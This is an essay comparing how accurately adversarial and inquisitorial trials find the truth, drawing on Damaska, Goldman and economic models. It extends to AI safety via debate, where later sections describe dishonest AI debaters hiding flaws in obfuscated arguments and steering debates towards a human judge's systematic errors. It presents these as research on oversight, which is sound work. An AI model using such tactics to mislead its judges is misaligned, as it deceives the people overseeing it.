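# How accurately adversarial and inquisitorial procedures find the truth, and whether lay judges can pick the better advocate

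## Two kinds of trial procedure and what counts as getting a case right

Courts use two main kinds of procedure to decide what happened in events that the judge and jury did not see. In an adversarial procedure, two opposed parties gather and present the evidence, and a largely passive decision-maker chooses between them. In an inquisitorial procedure, the decision-maker, or an official working for the court, gathers the evidence and questions the witnesses. England and the United States lean towards adversarial trials, while France and Germany lean towards inquisitorial ones. Under either procedure, the fact-finder is the judge, jury or other person who decides what happened.

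Lawyers were already arguing in the nineteenth century about whether adversarial or inquisitorial procedure finds the truth more often. Part of that question is whether people with no expertise can tell which of two persuasive advocates is right when one of them may be misleading. Jurors have always faced this problem, and more recently so have people who must judge arguments written by AI systems.

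### One accident, two trials

Suppose a car kills a cyclist at a junction just after dark, and the state charges the driver with manslaughter. A woman at a bus stop says the light was red. The driver's passenger says it was amber and the cyclist had no lamp. In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), the legal scholar Mirjan Damaska used a similar reckless-driving case to describe how each procedure handles witnesses.

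In an inquisitorial court, the woman and the passenger are both the court's witnesses. A state agency has usually collected the evidence. In Germany, section 160 of the *Criminal Procedure Code* requires prosecutors to look for exonerating circumstances as well as incriminating ones. Lawyers may not rehearse witnesses, and coaching one comes close to a crime. Before the trial, the judge reads a file (the dossier) that summarises what each witness knows, which makes it easier to question them usefully. At the hearing, the judge asks the woman to tell her story in her own words, then questions her, partly to test her credibility. The prosecution and the defence may then ask about whatever is left, which usually isn't much. The two sides argue openly against each other only after the evidence is in. The defendant has the last word before the court decides. In Germany, members of the public may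 sit alongside the professional judges, and a conviction requires two thirds of the votes.

In an adversarial court the woman is the prosecution's witness and the passenger is the defence's. Each has probably gone over the story in a lawyer's office first. The prosecutor takes the woman through her account with fairly narrow questions, and then the defence lawyer cross-examines her, asking how far away she was standing and whether she was looking at her phone. With the passenger, the defence lawyer goes first and the prosecutor cross-examines. The jurors, who have read nothing about the case, mostly listen and then choose between two one-sided accounts. A judge may ask questions, but asking too many can get the verdict overturned, and a judge who hasn't seen a file has little to base them on.

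Damaska expected each procedure to go wrong in its own way. An inquisitorial judge who has read the file starts with a theory. If the file suggests that the driver was speeding, the judge will tend to ask about speed, and will more easily take in answers that fit the theory than answers that don't. Jurors in an adversarial trial can hold off judgement for longer, and a hostile questioner may expose a faulty memory that a friendly one would miss. But the passenger who prepares with the defence lawyer may fill gaps in his memory with what the lawyer hopes to hear, and later sincerely remember having seen those things. Cross-examination can also make a reliable witness look unreliable. A fact that helps neither side may never reach the jury, and a juror who wants to know where the street lamp stood usually can't ask. Damaska guessed that inquisitorial courts get somewhat more information overall,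 though it may be less reliable. He declined to say which procedure was better, and he admitted that much of the psychology behind these worries was intuition.

Real systems mix the two. When Damaska wrote, Spain and the Scandinavian countries let the parties examine witnesses. German law had allowed cross-examination since 1877, but German courts didn't use it. Today the German code also lets a court agree on a sentence with the prosecution and the defence, normally in return for a confession, although the parties can't bargain over guilt. France's well-known investigating judges handle only a small minority of cases, and police and prosecutors investigate the rest.

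This complicates comparisons between countries and means that the style of questioning is only part of the difference. Damaska thought it was a fairly small part. He put more weight on who decides which facts are in dispute and who collects the evidence. In an adversarial trial, the two sides can agree to leave a fact out, or the defence can choose not to raise a point that might have helped. An inquisitorial court has to look into everything relevant to the charge. Adversarial courts also tend to have stricter rules about what evidence the fact-finder may hear. An experiment that changes only who asks the questions does not test the effects of these other differences.

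### Truth about what?

Damaska insisted on asking "Truth about what?" before comparing anything. Some of the disputed points in the accident case are external facts, such as the car's speed, the colour of the light and who was driving. Given decent evidence, these are fairly plainly true or false. Others are facts about the driver's mind, such as whether he saw the red light and went anyway. The court has to infer these from what he did, which is less reliable, but it can still get them right or wrong.

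To decide whether the driving was reckless, the court must measure the driver's conduct against a legal standard of care, so even a perfect film of the junction wouldn't settle the question. A correct answer here is one that fits the law. Two courts could agree on every fact about the crash and still disagree about recklessness without either making a factual mistake. Damaska therefore limited his comparison to findings of fact, and mainly to external facts.

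That restriction leaves out part of what judges do. They move back and forth between facts and law, since they can't tell which facts matter until they have some legal standard in mind. Damaska also suspected that courts in the two traditions have somewhat different aims, with continental courts applying precise written rules to a trimmed-down set of facts and Anglo-American courts giving more weight to the particulars of a case. If so, even experiments clearly showing that one procedure is better at establishing facts like a car's speed or the color of a traffic light wouldn't settle which is better at deciding whole cases.

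A bigger obstacle is that courts rarely learn the ground truth, meaning the correct answer, known independently of the procedure under test. Researchers need it to measure accuracy, which is the share of decisions that match the ground truth. Guessing between two answers gives an accuracy of 50%. The driver's trial ends with a verdict, and usually there is nothing to check it against afterwards. Damaska thought this made the accuracy of real courts nearly impossible to study.

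Damaska's alternative was for researchers to film a simulated crime (he suggested a killing by a drunken driver) and list every fact a careful viewer could observe. They would show the film to witnesses, then run mock trials under both procedures. Under each procedure, some fact-finders would start out expecting guilt and others wouldn't, making four types of trial. Each fact-finder would submit detailed findings for the researchers to check against the film. He proposed this partly because a well-known 1972 experiment on the two procedures had no independent answer to check its verdicts against. One weakness of the design is that one procedure might turn up facts that the other never reaches. Damaska proposed scoring only the facts that both covered, which would ignore any advantage in finding more of them.

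### Two ways to be wrong

Even when the truth of every case is known, a single accuracy figure can mislead, because a criminal court can make two different errors, convicting an innocent person or acquitting a guilty one. In his concurring opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970), Justice John Marshall Harlan explained how the standard of proof affects both. He wrote that a fact-finder can only form a belief about what probably happened, and the standard of proof sets how strong that belief must be. The case concerned a 12-year-old accused of stealing $112 from a pocketbook. The trial judge thought the child had probably done it, but was not convinced beyond a reasonable doubt. The outcome therefore depended on which standard applied, and the Supreme Court required proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

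A stricter standard of proof can reduce false convictions while increasing the total number of errors. In a hypothetical example, 100 drivers stand trial, 80 of them guilty and 20 innocent. Courts using a "more likely than not" standard convict 76 of the guilty and 6 of the innocent, which makes 10 errors, or 90% accuracy. Courts requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt convict 64 of the guilty and 1 of the innocent, which makes 17 errors, or 83% accuracy. Many people would prefer the second set of courts because they convict fewer innocent drivers. Damaska similarly argued that a procedure that counteracts a fact-finder's leaning towards guilt should produce fewer false convictions but may not get more cases right.

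The standard of proof should depend on how bad each kind of error is. A maxim usually credited to the jurist William Blackstone holds that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Suppose, in line with this, that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal. If *p* is the probability of guilt, the expected harm is 10 × (1 − *p*) from convicting and *p* from acquitting. The two are equal at *p* = 10/11, so a court should convict only above about 91%. If the errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is roughly Harlan's account of civil suits over money. A 91% threshold doesn't guarantee ten false acquittals for each false conviction, because the ratio also depends on how many innocent people come to trial and how strong the evidence is.

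The reasonable-doubt standard had no agreed purpose at first. Newman (2019) recounts that defence lawyers in the Irish treason cases of 1798 wanted it because they thought it would make the prosecution's job harder, while some prosecutors of the period wanted it because they thought they would otherwise have to remove all doubt. Protecting the innocent later became the accepted reason. The philosopher Larry Laudan has argued that this emphasis can go too far. In *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2012), he rejects the Blackstone ratio as a way to set the standard and would instead compare an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted with the risk of becoming a victim of crime.

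An acquittal can also be right in law and wrong in fact. A jury that puts the driver's guilt at 70% should acquit him. If he did run the red light, the verdict is wrong in fact even though the jury applied the law correctly. Most acquittals don't show whether this has happened. Laudan (2015) investigated the problem in *When the ‘Not-Guilty’ Falsely Pass for Innocent* using verdicts from Scotland. Juries there had a third verdict, "not proven", for defendants they thought probably guilty but not beyond a reasonable doubt. But even that verdict shows only what the jury believed. Laudan counted more than two dozen careful studies of false convictions and virtually no well-designed ones of false acquittals.

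### Which advocate is better?

"The better advocate" can mean the side with the stronger case, which the truth and the full evidence favour, or the side with the more skilled speaker. Much of the disagreement about adversarial trials comes from confusing the two. If a driver did run a red light, the prosecution has the stronger case, but the driver may have hired the better lawyer. An adversarial trial works as a way of finding the truth only if fact-finders mostly decide on the strength of the case and aren't too swayed by the lawyers' skill.

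This is hardest for a lay judge, a fact-finder without expertise in the disputed question. Suppose each side in the accident case calls an engineer, and the engineers disagree about the car's speed. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a novice can ever have good reason to trust one such expert over the other while remaining a novice. A juror can check some obvious things about an ordinary eyewitness, such as whether the woman was really at the bus stop and how good her eyesight is. But the juror can't check many of the engineers' important claims, or tell how well those claims support the conclusion.

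Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that could still help. One is the argument itself. If one engineer answers every objection and the other leaves objections standing, that is some sign of greater expertise, even to a novice who can't assess the answers. He distinguished this from debating skill and warned that quick, smooth replies may show only good coaching. The novice can also look at the two experts' credentials and ratings by other experts, their interests and biases, their past records, and how many other experts agree with each.

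On experts' interests, Goldman cited a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The gap gives a novice a reason to be cautious about company-funded studies, though it doesn't prove them wrong. Goldman thought track records were perhaps the best evidence, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today, such as an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse. But a juror can't look up how often each engineer has been right.

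Counting experts is trickier than it looks. Let *H* be the claim that the car was speeding, and let *X* and *Y* stand for two engineers each saying so. In Goldman's Bayesian treatment, the weight of their joint testimony is

$$\frac{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid H)}{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

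Suppose the first engineer is twice as likely to report speeding when it happened as when it didn't, so the first fraction is 2. If the second engineer is equally good and worked independently, the second fraction is also 2, and the two reports together multiply the odds of speeding by 4. But if the second engineer is just as likely to echo the first when the claim is false as when it is true, the second fraction is 1 and the second report doesn't change the odds. A novice therefore needs to know how the experts reached their views as well as how many there are. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that relying on the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions doesn't hold in general and that his formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption.

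Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic about all of Goldman's criteria. He expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert can debate too. He also thinks it takes real expertise to tell whether a field's consensus is suitably independent. In his view, people use Goldman's criteria only to extend trust they already have to new sources, so the criteria help least when someone has no idea whom to trust. Levy's argument is about public controversies such as climate change, where nobody presides and the dispute can run for decades. A trial at least forces each expert to answer the other's points before the same audience. Experiments can test whether that is enough to help a lay judge.

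### Where the evidence comes from

Studies of trial accuracy differ mainly in how researchers know the right answer. In formal models, the theorist stipulates it, then works out what rival advocates would disclose and what a rational fact-finder would conclude. These models can show when competition between advocates should reveal the truth, but not how often real people behave that way. In laboratory experiments, researchers write or film the facts, so they can measure accuracy directly, but the cases are artificial, the stakes are low and the fact-finders are often students.

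Court records cover cases with real stakes, but researchers usually have no independent way to check whether the verdict was correct. They can measure how often judges and juries agree, or whether better lawyers get better results for similar clients. But judges and juries can agree on a wrong verdict, and a better result for the client isn't necessarily a more accurate one. Later exonerations come close to establishing the truth, but only for the false convictions that somebody discovers.

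Experiments with AI advocates use questions whose correct answers the researchers know. In a typical debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do, sometimes about a text that only the models can read. Researchers then count how often the judge picks the correct answer, and can compare this with how often the judge is right after hearing a single advocate. There are usually no witnesses to find or prepare, so these experiments are more relevant to how judges choose between advocates than to how evidence is gathered.

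## What formal models predict about rival advocates and weak judges

Economists have modelled trials as games since at least the 1980s. Each model specifies what each party knows, what it can hide or fake, and how well the judge understands the parties' motives. The economist then looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody would gain by changing only their own. Some models favour adversarial procedure and others inquisitorial. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how easily the parties can lie.

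### Parties that can hide facts but not fake them

Suppose the family of the dead cyclist sues the driver for damages, and the car has a recorder that logged its speed. The driver can produce the log or withhold it, but he can't alter it. A sceptical judge can learn the speed without an opposing party. A driver who was doing 30 mph will show the log. The judge can then infer that a silent driver was going faster than 30, so a driver who was doing 31 will show his log too, rather than be grouped with drivers who were doing 50. The same reasoning applies at each higher speed, until only the fastest driver gains nothing by disclosing his log.

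This only works if the judge knows that the log exists and what the driver would want to hide. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between parties can make up for a judge's lack of that knowledge. In general it can't, but if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the judge's need for background knowledge and strategic sense. Even a judge who believes whatever evidence she sees will get the right answer if, whenever she is about to make a mistake, one party would gain from correcting it and has the evidence to do so. A suit between the driver and the family over one sum of money fits this description, provided both have a copy of the log, because whichever side it helps will produce it.

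Rivalry between the parties doesn't bring out a fact that hurts them both. Suppose the driver and the car's manufacturer blame each other for the crash, and both knew that the brakes had failed a month earlier. Each would pay more if the court found out, so neither brings it up. Damaska worried about such facts, which help neither side, and giving the same two parties better lawyers won't solve the problem.

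### Reading something into silence

Often a party has no evidence to produce, and the judge can't tell whether the party has none or is hiding it. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared the two procedures under this uncertainty. To keep the comparison fair, he assumed that an investigating judge would be as well informed, on average, as the two parties. He still found adversarial procedure strictly better, because the judge can put the burden of proof on the party more likely to have evidence.

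A simplified version of the model has 100 suits like the cyclist's, and the driver was speeding in 50 of them. The driver owns the recorder, so he has conclusive proof of his speed 80% of the time, whether or not he was speeding. The family has proof 40% of the time. An investigating judge would find it 60% of the time, the average of the two.

Of the 50 careful drivers, 40 prove that they were careful and 10 have no evidence. Of the 50 speeding drivers, the family catches 20. The other 30 cases reach the judge with no evidence, because drivers withhold any proof of their own speeding. That makes 40 cases without evidence, and the driver was speeding in 30 of them. If the judge rules against the driver in all 40, she makes 10 mistakes, for an accuracy of 90%. The investigating judge finds proof in 60 cases and has to guess in 40, so she gets about 20 wrong, for an accuracy of 80%.

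The adversarial judge does better only because of how she treats silence. If she tossed a coin whenever neither party produced proof, she would also be right 80% of the time. In this simplified version, her advantage also disappears when both parties are equally likely to have proof, because silence then favors neither side. Shin's 1996 working paper attributes his result to increasing returns from improving one party's information. For example, if the driver has proof 90% of the time and the family 30%, the investigating judge stays at 80% and the adversarial judge rises to 95%.

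A criminal court usually can't use this, because the presumption of innocence puts the burden on the prosecution even when the defendant is more likely to know what happened. If the adversarial judge in the example has to find for the driver in every silent case, she gets 30 cases wrong and her accuracy falls to 70%. An investigating judge under the same rule would get 20 wrong, so the inquisitorial procedure becomes the more accurate one. Neither judge would ever find against a careful driver, which is the purpose of the presumption.

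### Who searches harder

Shin's comparison mostly leaves out how evidence is gathered, which involves paying engineers and tracking down witnesses. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked whether it is better to hire one neutral investigator or two partisans to do this work. Their key assumption is that pay can depend on the final decision but not on how hard anyone searched.

Suppose there may be evidence for the driver and evidence for the family. Searching for either side's evidence costs 1 and succeeds 30% of the time. If the searches turn up evidence for only one side, the court moves in that side's direction. If they turn up both or neither, the court leaves things as they are. A neutral investigator receives a bonus whenever the court moves. One search earns the bonus with probability 0.3. Two searches earn it with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, because a second discovery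 cancels the first. The second search adds only 0.12, so the bonus must be at least 1/0.12, or about 8.3, to make that search worthwhile. The expected payment is then 0.42 × 8.3, or about 3.5, while the two searches cost 2.

Two advocates cost less than one neutral investigator. Each gets a bonus only when the court moves their way, which happens with probability 0.21 if both search. A bonus of about 4.8 is enough to make each of them search, and the expected total cost is 2. If each search instead succeeds half the time, a second search doesn't raise the neutral investigator's chance of a bonus, so no bonus of this kind will get him to search twice.

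This is a good argument against paying investigators by results. It is a weaker argument against using a salaried official who takes pride in the work or has a superior who reads the file. Kim (2014), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition*, compares the accuracy of the two procedures in a model and likewise finds that advocates put in more effort.

Each advocate shows the court only the most helpful results, so more searching doesn't always mean better evidence. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compared a model of an adversarial court, which bases its estimate on the most favourable piece of evidence from each party, with one of an inquisitorial court, which uses a plain average of neutral evidence. They found that neither court always does better.

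Suppose the car was doing 40 mph and each engineer's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere from 30 to 50. If each side hires five engineers and presents the estimate that most helps its case, the family's will average about 47 and the driver's about 33. The midpoint is 40, so the biases cancel. But if the driver can afford only one engineer, his estimate averages 40 and the midpoint rises to about 43. In the model from *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, by Demougin and Deffains, the adversarial procedure delivers any given level of justice more cheaply, but a party's wealth limits how much it can investigate. The inquisitorial procedure may still be better because the state controls all the spending.

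### When cross-examination makes things worse

Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, found conditions under which cross-examination makes verdicts less accurate. In their model, a plaintiff and a defendant spend money looking for evidence. There may be only one piece, which is informative but fallible, or also a second, which settles the matter. A plaintiff who finds both can show the helpful first piece and hide the second. Cross-examination is an imperfect test of whether he has done this, so honest plaintiffs sometimes fail it.

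The defendant's lawyer wants the plaintiff to fail cross-examination as often as possible. She therefore makes her questions as harsh as she can while ensuring that the judge will still rule against him if he fails. When he does fail, the judge thinks he is exactly as likely to be right as wrong. Ruling against him is then no more accurate than ruling for him, so the cross-examination only replaces some wrongful wins with an equal number of wrongful losses.

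Cross-examination also changes what people do before the trial. The plaintiff has less reason to search for evidence because he is less likely to win with what he finds. The defendant also searches less, since she can attack the plaintiff's evidence without finding any of her own. Redirect examination, in which the plaintiff's lawyer asks follow-up questions, restrains harsh cross-examination because it can expose questioning that was too tough. The table gives a numerical example from Fluet and Lanzi.

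| | No questioning | Cross-examination only | Cross-examination and redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's chance of finding the evidence | 86% | 79% | 84% |
| Defendant's chance of finding the evidence | 50% | 31% | 41% |
| Honest plaintiffs who fail | – | 44% | 5% |
| Concealing plaintiffs who fail | – | 85% | 55% |
| Correct decisions | 76.8% | 73.7% | 77.4% |

A judge who saw all the evidence directly would be right 85% of the time. Fluet and Lanzi also tried a kind of questioning that more readily makes people look dishonest. Accuracy was then 71.7% with cross-examination alone and 76.0% with redirect added, so even the full common-law procedure was slightly less accurate than no questioning. These figures depend on parameters they chose, so the direction of the differences matters more than their size.

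Common-law trials allow redirect, so the bad case is more relevant to tribunals that restrict it. Fluet and Lanzi also show that cross-examination plus redirect gives the judge the same information she would get by asking the questions herself with the same tools. In this model, partisan questioning therefore has no advantage at the hearing over questioning by an active judge.

### Lies that cost something

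These models assume that parties can't forge anything, but a real party can find an expert who will stretch a number. The expert may charge more for stretching it further. In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, Emons and Fluet (2009) assume that each party pays a fixed cost to testify, plus an extra cost that rises with the square of the exaggeration. Both parties know the true damages, but the judge knows only the average for similar cases.

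Suppose average damages are $100,000 and testifying costs $10,000. In the adversarial equilibrium, the parties stay silent if true damages are within $10,000 of the average, and the judge awards $100,000. If true damages are $108,000, for example, the plaintiff gets $8,000 too little. Outside that range, only the party with the favourable evidence testifies, and it exaggerates. If true damages are $120,000, the plaintiff claims about $128,400. The judge knows how much a plaintiff in that position will exaggerate, so she discounts the claim and awards $120,000.

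An inquisitorial judge in this model decides whom to hear. She can order testimony in every case and correct for the exaggeration, so she can avoid every mistake, and inquisitorial procedure is better on accuracy alone. But Emons and Fluet rank the procedures by the cost of errors plus the cost of testifying, and on that measure the adversarial procedure can do better when accuracy is moderately important. In the 2011 version of the paper, the inquisitorial procedure does better however important accuracy is, if the parties would spend heavily on falsification and appearing costs them little. The judge then hears both parties at once, and each exaggerates less because she gives each claim less weight.

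All this requires the judge to know exactly how much to discount. A juror who took the $128,400 claim at face value would award $8,400 too much, and one who assumed that all plaintiffs double their claims would make a much larger error.

Even a perfectly rational judge choosing between two options can't always correct for lies. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari 2021) models two parties who know how strong the plaintiff's case is and each report a number to the judge. A bigger lie reduces the liar's payoff more. Each party randomizes between telling the truth and exaggerating, so the other can't predict its report. When the parties have equal stakes and lose equally from lying, the judge sides with whichever report is more extreme.

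In this example, the strength of the case is a number from −1 to 1, and the plaintiff deserves to win if it is above 0. Winning is worth about 1 to each party, and a lie reduces the liar's payoff by the square of the lie's size. Vaccari's formulas then give the following results.

| Strength of the plaintiff's case | Plaintiff exaggerates | Defendant lies | Judge gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
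| 0.1 | 96% | 51% | 29% |
| 0.3 | 49% | 4% | 4% |
| 0.4 or more | never | never | never |

In close cases, the party in the right exaggerates more often than the party in the wrong, because a plaintiff who tells the truth loses to a defendant who exaggerates. Catching a party exaggerating is therefore poor evidence that they deserve to lose.

If cases of every strength are equally common, the judge in this example is wrong about 7% of the time. To do better, an investigating judge who guesses whenever they fail to find the truth would need to find it in more than 86% of cases. Vaccari proves more generally that a good enough investigator beats the adversarial procedure, however expensive lying is. Shin had suspected that his own ranking might not hold if parties could misrepresent the facts.

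Vaccari's result is narrower than it may sound, because Vaccari lets the investigator be as good as necessary, while Shin held the investigator to the parties' average level of knowledge. But Vaccari's parties also know everything. If they could hide facts but not distort them, Milgrom and Roberts's reasoning implies they would reveal the whole truth, and the best investigator could only match the adversarial procedure. So lying does make it possible for a good enough investigator to do better, although the proof doesn't show whether real investigators are that good.

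Advocates can also stretch the interpretation of evidence that both sides accept. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models a court that must pick one of two partisan readings and can't always tell which fits the evidence better. A more extreme reading is less likely to win but benefits the advocate more if it does. The court's either/or choice therefore limits exaggeration somewhat, even when nobody can prove it.

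### When talk is cheap

Cheap talk consists of statements that are free to make, that nobody can check and that carry no penalty if false. If two advocates have directly opposed interests and can offer only cheap talk, the judge should ignore them both.

Suppose the judge has a rule for turning two speeches into a verdict, and the lawyers know it. The family's lawyer and the driver's lawyer both want to win whether or not the driver was speeding, and each can say the same things in either case. They are therefore playing the same game whatever the truth is. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each side has a fixed chance of winning when both play their best. If the family's lawyer wins 60% of the time when the driver was speeding, she also wins 60% of the time when he wasn't.

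If half of all drivers were speeding, this judge is right half the time, which is no better than chance. If 70% were speeding, she is right 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54% of the time, while ruling against every driver would be right 70% of the time. Under these assumptions, even a mediocre investigator who sometimes finds real evidence produces more accurate rulings than two brilliant advocates.

Trials aren't pure cheap talk, because witnesses risk prosecution for perjury and some of what they say can be checked. Vaccari notes that in models with several advisers, the full truth can come out in various ways, and advisers whose interests partly overlap with the judge's have less reason to mislead her. An honest case may also have features that a liar can't copy. If the honest advocate is more convincing 60% of the time, a judge who goes with her impression will be right 60% of the time. Experiments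 have to measure that percentage because theory can't supply it.

### Narrowing a lie to one step

An argument between two AI systems resembles cheap talk, because the systems can say anything and the human judge may be unable to check most of it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) argued in *AI Safety via Debate* that the judge can still find the truth if the debate ends at something small enough to check.

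Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with about a million steps. The judge can check one step but not all of them. She asks each debater for the intermediate result at the halfway point. If they agree on it, their first disagreement must be in the second half. If they don't, it is in the first half, and she can ignore the second. She then asks about the midpoint of the half in dispute, and keeps halving the disputed part this way. After 20 rounds, the debaters agree on the result of one step and disagree on the result of the next. The judge does that next step herself and learns who lied.

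Debates about messier questions would work in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that writes a large piece of software and a second that reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value. The coder traces through the function, the reviewer objects to a single call to a software library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use, so the human judge only has to look up the version number.

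Irving and colleagues expressed this in terms of computational complexity, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time can check a single written proof, which covers the class of problems called NP. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. This class includes everything a computer can work out with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes, and most experts think it is much larger than NP.

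The cheap-talk result doesn't apply to debate because the judge checks the last step, and a liar loses there. An honest debater can therefore make moves that a dishonest one can't make without losing. But this holds only if the honest debater can find the false step and the judge gets the final check right. Both assumptions have turned out to be problematic.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

In the million-step calculation, the honest debater knows the right value at every step. But a dishonest debater could break an easy question into 100 hard subclaims, one of which is false, so that neither debater can find the false one. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong, so one of the subclaims must be false, but has only a 1% chance of guessing which. If the judge accepts the argument when a challenge fails, the dishonest debater nearly always wins.

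This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, which Barnes described in 2020. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation emerged naturally in her practical experiments. The judge can't simply penalise arguments that nobody can check, because a correct argument about a hard subject may look the same.

One way round the problem is to make debaters write out a complete argument that a human could check at any point. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras showed that an honest debater with limited computing power can always win under this rule. The drawback is the amount of writing, since the AI coder would have to document how and why every part of its software works before the review began.

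The 2025 proposal instead changes what the honest debater has to do. One AI, the prover, breaks the question into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover must then pick one of those probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

In the example with 100 subclaims, the estimator can give each one a 99% probability of being true, which allows for one being false, without knowing which one it is. A prover that can't find the flaw either has no good way to challenge these estimates. If it bet that a randomly chosen estimate was too low, it would win a little 99 times in 100 and lose a lot once, so it would break even. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than its opponent.

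The drawback is that some correct arguments lose. Suppose an honest prover has a valid proof with 100 steps, all of which must hold, and the estimator puts each step at 99%. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so the prover has little to attack. But if the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The theorem therefore guarantees a win for an honest prover only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't much change the probability of the conclusion. A long chain of deductions may not be stable, whereas an argument that some software works might be if it rests on hundreds of overlapping tests.

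Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this failure is on the safe side, since the protocol rejects some true claims but shouldn't accept false ones. They also argue that people should be suspicious of any argument that depends on combining many rough judgements very precisely. That seems right for arguments about whether a policy is fair, but it is less reassuring in mathematics, where long chains of exact steps are normal. Stability has also been hard to define correctly. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier draft, which defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others. The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim by itself.

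### Judges with blind spots

All these proofs assume that the human judge answers the small final questions correctly. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) lists several ways real debates could depart from the ideal. The judge might be biased, or a debater might find and exploit a flaw in the judge. Stronger debaters may win from weaker positions. A losing debater may complicate matters on purpose, because a more random result improves its chances.

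Random mistakes by the judge are fairly harmless, since asking again or asking more people will usually fix them. Systematic mistakes are worse. Suppose a judge is reliably wrong about 1% of small questions. This would hardly matter if debates ended at random questions, but a dishonest debater can choose how to break up the problem and steer the debate towards a question the judge always gets wrong. The honest side could then lose every debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists good human input among debate's requirements, along with a solution to obfuscated arguments. A second UK AISI post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, calls systematic human error a weak point for debate and describes protocol changes that would partly reduce it.

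Voudouris and colleagues developed this objection in 2026. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises their work as showing that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and as arguing that diverse juries may reduce the risk. Voudouris and colleagues also stress that judges should be tested on the worst claims a debater could steer towards, since a judge's average performance may look fine.

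The mathematical case for juries goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. If 11 jurors are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 92% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, which is worse than a single juror. A skilled liar who has learned what the jurors fail to notice can lower each juror's accuracy from 70% to 40%.

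Independence matters just as much as individual accuracy. *SLMJury* (2026), a paper on panels of AI judges, gives a formula for how much the panel's average error varies. With *K* judges, an individual error rate of ε and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the variance is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{K}\,[1+(K-1)\rho]$$

With 11 judges and a correlation of 0.5, the term in square brackets is 6, so the panel averages out errors no better than two independent judges would. With a correlation of 1, the extra judges add nothing. Voudouris and colleagues therefore predict that majority voting won't remove a bias that the jurors share.

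A diverse jury is harder for a dishonest debater to fool because its members share fewer blind spots. If three jurors each have blind spots covering 1% of questions, and the blind spots are unrelated, at least two jurors will share one on only about 0.03% of questions. A debater that can search through enough questions may still find one of those. How much diversity helps depends on how different the jurors' mistakes are.

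### Assumptions and predicted winners

| Model | What the parties can do | What the judge must be able to do | Predicted winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milgrom and Roberts | Hide facts but not fake them | Very little, if the parties' interests are opposed enough | Adversarial procedure reveals the truth |
| Shin | Hide facts, and may have none | Know which party is more likely to have evidence | Adversarial procedure, against an equally informed investigator |
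| Dewatripont and Tirole | Search for evidence, with pay based on the decision | Act on what they find | Two advocates, who search at lower cost |
| Kobayashi and Froeb | Present only their most favourable evidence | Combine the two extremes | Neither in general |
| Fluet and Lanzi | Hide facts and question each other | Draw correct inferences from the answers | No questioning beats cross-examination alone; with redirect it depends |
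| Emons and Fluet | Exaggerate at a cost | Know exactly how much to discount | Inquisitorial procedure on accuracy; either one once costs count |
| Vaccari | Exaggerate at a cost | Understand both parties' incentives | Inquisitorial procedure, if the investigator is good enough |
| Cheap talk | Say anything for free | Nothing helps | Inquisitorial procedure, if the investigator finds anything useful |
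| Irving and colleagues | Argue down to one small step | Check that step correctly | The honest debater |
| Debate with obfuscated arguments | Build arguments whose flaws neither side can find | Check small steps correctly | Often the dishonest debater |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Challenge specific probabilities | Check small steps correctly | The honest debater, though a true claim needs a stable argument |
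| Voudouris and colleagues | Steer towards the judge's systematic errors | Avoid errors that a debater can exploit | Possibly the dishonest debater; diverse juries may help |

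## Experiments that compare adversarial and inquisitorial procedure directly

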